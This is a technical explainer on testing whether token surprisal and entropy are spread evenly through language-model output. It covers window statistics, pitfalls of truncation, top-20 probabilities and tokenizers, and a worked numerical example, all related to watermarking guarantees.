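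Zamir writes in the January 2024 preprint that the score for this example counted only the first four of the 15 binary symbols in each token, which was useful because Llama 2 has "a relatively low generation entropy". When the model is choosing between two tokens with unrelated codes, the codes differ within the first four symbols 15 times in 16, so ignoring the other 11 symbols discards little of the surprisal but most of the chance variation. The published version mentions neither this adjustment nor the low entropy.

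## How to test whether entropy is spread evenly enough

Anyone with access to a model's probabilities could check a response for a long stretch without entropy by recording each token's surprisal and finding the window with the lowest total. The calculation is simple, but several common shortcuts make entropy look more evenly spread than it is.

### A statistic for each reading

| Reading of "roughly constant" | What to compute |
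|---|---|
| (a) The average is the same at every position | Mean surprisal at each position over many texts, with a confidence interval |
| (b) Surprisal varies little within a text | The variance in each text, and the correlation between tokens a given distance apart |
| (c) The total grows in proportion to length | Total surprisal against length |
| (d) Every long window holds a minimum amount | The lowest total over all windows of each length, for each text |
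| (e) In every long window, a fixed share of tokens carry some minimum | The lowest share of such tokens in any window of each length, for each text |

The test for (a) needs many texts. If surprisal at a given position has a standard deviation of 3 bits between texts, the average over 400 texts has a margin of error of about 0.3 bits either way, and the average over 10,000 texts has one of 0.06. This is why Verma and colleagues got such a noisy curve from 400 *Wall Street Journal* articles.

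Variance isn't enough for (b) because it ignores the order of the tokens. One alternative is autocorrelation, the correlation between the entropies of nearby tokens. Another is to average over overlapping windows and measure how much the averages vary. *MathSight* (2025), a benchmark of university-level mathematics, does this with a measure of model confidence, reporting both the standard deviation of the window averages and that standard deviation divided by their mean.

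The tests for (d) and (e) judge each text separately, so the natural result to report is the share of texts that fail. For Zamir's theorem, the window to check is the worst one, because every long window must have enough surprisal. The substitution-resistant watermark by Mazor and colleagues needs only one long window with enough open tokens, so its test should look for the best window.

### From prompts to a list of numbers

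1. Choose the model and the prompts. The prompts should include tasks that invite copying, such as quoting a contract or filling in a form, because empty windows are most likely there. In text written by search agents, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that tokens matching the source text had about 0.7 bits less surprisal on average than other tokens.
2. Sample responses at the temperature and truncation settings that the product actually uses, and let them end naturally.
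3. For every token, save its identity and the probabilities the software drew it from, after temperature and truncation.
4. Compute each token's surprisal and, if possible, the next-token entropy at its position.
5. Compute the statistics for each text, and only then combine texts. Tokens in one text are related, and so are responses to one prompt, so a confidence interval should come from resampling whole prompts.

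Step 3 is easy to get wrong because software may report the model's unmodified probabilities. Suppose top-p is 0.9 and the most likely token has a probability of exactly 90 percent. Truncation removes all the other tokens, so this one carries 0 bits, but its unmodified probability gives 0.15 bits. Over 1,000 such tokens, the error adds up to 152 bits. Yang and colleagues avoid this by calculating entropy from the truncated probabilities.

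### Surprisal is cheaper and entropy is steadier

Surprisal takes less computation, but entropy doesn't depend on which token happened to come up.

If 100 positions all have the probabilities listed earlier for the token after "The storm reached", their total entropy is exactly 200 bits. Their total surprisal also averages 200 bits, but with a standard deviation of about 14 bits. The difference matters more at nearly forced positions. If one token has a probability of 99 percent and another has 1 percent, 100 such positions have 8.1 bits of entropy, but in 37 percent of texts the likelier token comes up every time and the total surprisal is only 1.45 bits.

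This noise soon becomes unimportant for averages, because average surprisal converges to average entropy. Yang and colleagues found that it was small enough after about 20 tokens. They recommend calculating exact entropy for responses shorter than a cut-off between 20 and 50 tokens, and using surprisal for longer ones. The lowest window is more sensitive to noise, because searching for the minimum tends to pick windows where likely tokens happened to come up.

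It would be sensible to record both surprisal and entropy, because they answer different questions. Christ and Gunn define their conditions by the surprisal of the text actually written, as does Zamir, so a window whose surprisal is low by chance fails them. Entropy is better for finding where only one next token was likely.

Neither quantity solves the problem of rare responses. Suppose nine responses in ten have 10 bits of entropy and the tenth has 200, for an average of 29. Four samples will miss the rare kind 66 percent of the time and give an estimate of 10. Bahri and Wieting used four samples per prompt to sort prompts into five groups. Four may be enough for that, but it is too few to measure the entropy of any one prompt.

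### A series that passes every test but one

Here are the invented surprisals of 20 tokens, in bits:

2 3 1 4 2 3 5 0 0 0 0 0 0 5 3 2 4 1 3 2

Suppose a scheme needs an average of at least 1 bit per token in every window of five tokens or more.

| Test | Result | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each half | 2 bits per token in both | yes |
| Trend | none, since the series is the same in both directions | yes |
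| Straight line fitted to the running total | accounts for 95 percent of the variance | yes |
| Correlation between neighbouring tokens | 0.14, well within the range expected by chance | yes |
| Totals of four separate blocks of five | 12, 8, 8 and 12 bits | yes |
| Lowest total in any window of five | 0 bits | no |

The separate blocks miss the gap because it spans the boundary between the second and third blocks, so the window has to move one token at a time. This takes little computation if you keep a running total of surprisal, because a window's surprisal is the total at its end minus the total just before it starts. Here the total is 20 bits after the seventh token and still 20 after the twelfth, so tokens 8 to 12 have zero surprisal.

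Repeating the search for other window lengths gives:

| Window length (tokens) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total (bits) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| Required (bits) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 15 |

Every window of eight tokens or more meets the requirement. Eight corresponds to r₀ in Zamir's theorem. Researchers should publish the whole row of lowest totals so that readers can compare it with the minimum for any scheme.

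The test for reading (e) counts the tokens that carry at least 1 bit. There are 14 among the 20 tokens, but only 4 in each of the worst ten-token windows and none in the worst five-token windows.

Shuffling the series tests whether the gap could be due to chance. If the same 20 values were in random order, five or more zeros would appear in a row in only about one in 170 shuffles. The zeros in this series are therefore clustered, even though the correlation between neighbouring values is too weak to show it.

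### Averages, endings and cut-offs

Averaging over texts can hide the gap completely. Suppose 1,000 texts each contain this series, starting at a random point and wrapping round at the end. The mean is about 2 bits at every position, yet 85 percent of the texts have an empty window of five tokens. Yang and colleagues give a smaller example for their branching factor. It is 2 both for a model with two equally likely tokens at each of two steps and for a model with four equally likely tokens at the first step and only one at the second.

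Texts that end early change the average at later positions. Suppose half the responses have 100 tokens at 3 bits each and the other half have 1,000 tokens at 1 bit each. Entropy is constant within each response, but the mean drops from 2 bits to 1 after the hundredth token because only the long responses remain. If you count finished responses as 0 bits, the mean drops to 0.5 instead. The simplest solution is to group responses by length and plot each group separately. Setting a minimum length, as Bahri and Wieting did, also keeps the sample the same, but it produces text that the models wouldn't normally write.

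Trend tests depend on where the series stops, as Verma and colleagues warned about their own results. Suppose the mean surprisals at successive positions are 6, 4, 3, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, then keep rising by 0.1. A Mann–Kendall test compares every pair of positions. Over the first six positions, surprisal falls in 12 pairs and rises in 3, which suggests a decline. Over the first 12, it falls in 30 pairs and rises in 36. It is better to choose the range in advance, treat the opening separately and report the size of the change in bits.

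### When the interface returns only 20 probabilities

Many programs report probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position. *TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a method for training reasoning models, calculates entropy from the top 20 probabilities, treating all other tokens as having zero probability.

Calculating entropy from only the top 20 tokens can make a high-entropy position look nearly deterministic. With 1,024 equally likely tokens, the true entropy is 10 bits, but the top 20 contribute only 20 × 10/1,024, or about 0.2 bits. Rescaling the 20 probabilities to add up to 1 gives 4.3 bits, still less than half the true value.

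The missing part has limits that anyone can calculate. If the unlisted tokens have a total probability of r and the vocabulary has V tokens, they add between

r × log₂(1/r) and r × log₂((V − 20)/r)

bits. When r is 0.1 percent and V is 100,277, as for GPT-4, this is between 0.01 and 0.03 bits. The top 20 are therefore good enough to confirm that a position is nearly forced. Where r is large, the limits are too far apart to be useful, and surprisal is the better choice, provided the program also reports the probability of the token it drew.

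The problem disappears if the software can draw only from the 20 most probable tokens. *TreeAdv* used top-k sampling with k = 20 and a top-p of 0.7 in its experiments, so it met this condition, although an exact calculation would still have to rescale the probabilities of the tokens kept.

### Different tokens and different models

The measured spread of entropy in a text can depend on the tokenizer. Suppose "photosynthesis" carries 6 bits. If it is a single token, the average is 6 bits per token and all the tokens carry at least 1 bit. If it is split into three tokens with 6, 0 and 0 bits, the average is 2 bits and only a third of the tokens carry at least 1 bit. A window of 1,000 tokens also covers less text when the tokens are shorter.

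Verma and colleagues dealt with this by adding up the surprisals of the pieces of each word. Yang and colleagues advise against comparing raw branching factors between model families, and instead compare base and post-trained models that share a tokenizer. Bits per character would also work for comparing models. But to test a particular watermark or steganography scheme, you have to use that scheme's own units, which in Zamir's scheme are binary symbols.

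Saving the original tokens also matters. Bahri and Wieting converted responses to plain text and split them into tokens again before scoring, as a real detector would have to. The new tokens may differ from the ones the model chose, and then the saved probabilities no longer match them.

Scoring the text with a second model gives the cross-entropy, which can be high even where the first model gave the next token a probability near 1. Suppose the first model reproduces a 100-token passage, giving each token a probability of 99.9 percent. The passage's total surprisal is about 0.14 bits under that model, but 200 bits under a second model that gives each token a probability of 1/4.

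Leaving out the prompt has a similar effect, even with the right model. Bahri and Wieting point out that detectors of machine-written text usually calculate likelihood from an empty prompt, which they call incorrect because the true likelihood is an average over all the prompts that might have produced the text. A test of evenness doesn't need that average, since the researcher knows the prompt and can include it.

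### The lowest window falls as texts get longer

A longer text has more windows, so its lowest-entropy window tends to be lower. If each separate window has a 1 percent chance of being empty, a text with 10 windows has about a 10 percent chance of containing an empty one, and a text with 100 has a 63 percent chance. A model that writes longer responses can therefore seem to spread entropy less evenly than another model, even when their windows are equally likely to be empty.

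The best measurements of this effect come from research on choosing between a model's attempts at a problem. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduced a method that averages the model's confidence over every 2,048-token window and rates each attempt by its lowest average. Confidence here is the unweighted average surprisal of the most likely candidate tokens. It is high when one token has almost all the probability, because the others are then extremely improbable.

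Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this rating on 8,000 solutions to mathematics problems by a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. To rule out differences between solutions, Mallappa took individual long solutions and compared the lowest window in the first 2,048 tokens with the lowest in the first 6,144:

| Version of the solution | Fall in lowest confidence, competition problems | Fall in lowest confidence, school problems |
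|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Same speeds of variation, random timing | 1.10 | 0.75 |

When Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values, the fall shrank to 0.15. Averaging 2,048 unrelated values reduces their standard deviation by a factor of about 45, so the shuffled windows should have similar averages. In the original order, confidence drifts slowly, so a whole window can be well above or below the average. The second row of the table comes from artificial series that keep the strength of the slow and fast variations but randomise their timing. Their lowest confidence fell even further, so slow drift is enough to explain the result.

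Mallappa also found that confidence drops sharply at words such as "Wait" and takes about 50 tokens to recover. Uncertain tokens therefore come in groups, at least in this model's reasoning. This adds to the indirect evidence that entropy is clustered in model-written text, but it doesn't show how often windows are empty. A test of reading (d) needs the windows where the model was most sure of the next token, not those with the lowest confidence. Confidence also can't be converted into bits, because it depends on how improbable the unlikely candidates are.

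The purpose of the test determines whether the effect of length is an error. It is an error when comparing two models, so the texts should be the same length or be cut to match. For a guarantee that covers every window, the effect is real, because a longer response has more windows where the guarantee could fail.

A search of preprints found no study that reports the lowest surprisal over all windows of a given length for any recent model. Measuring it should not take much computing time. Mallappa generated 22 million tokens and recorded the top 20 probabilities at every position in 84 minutes on one graphics card, and Yang and colleagues have published the code for their entropy measurements. The test would need many responses, because even if none of 3,000 independent responses had an empty window, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000.
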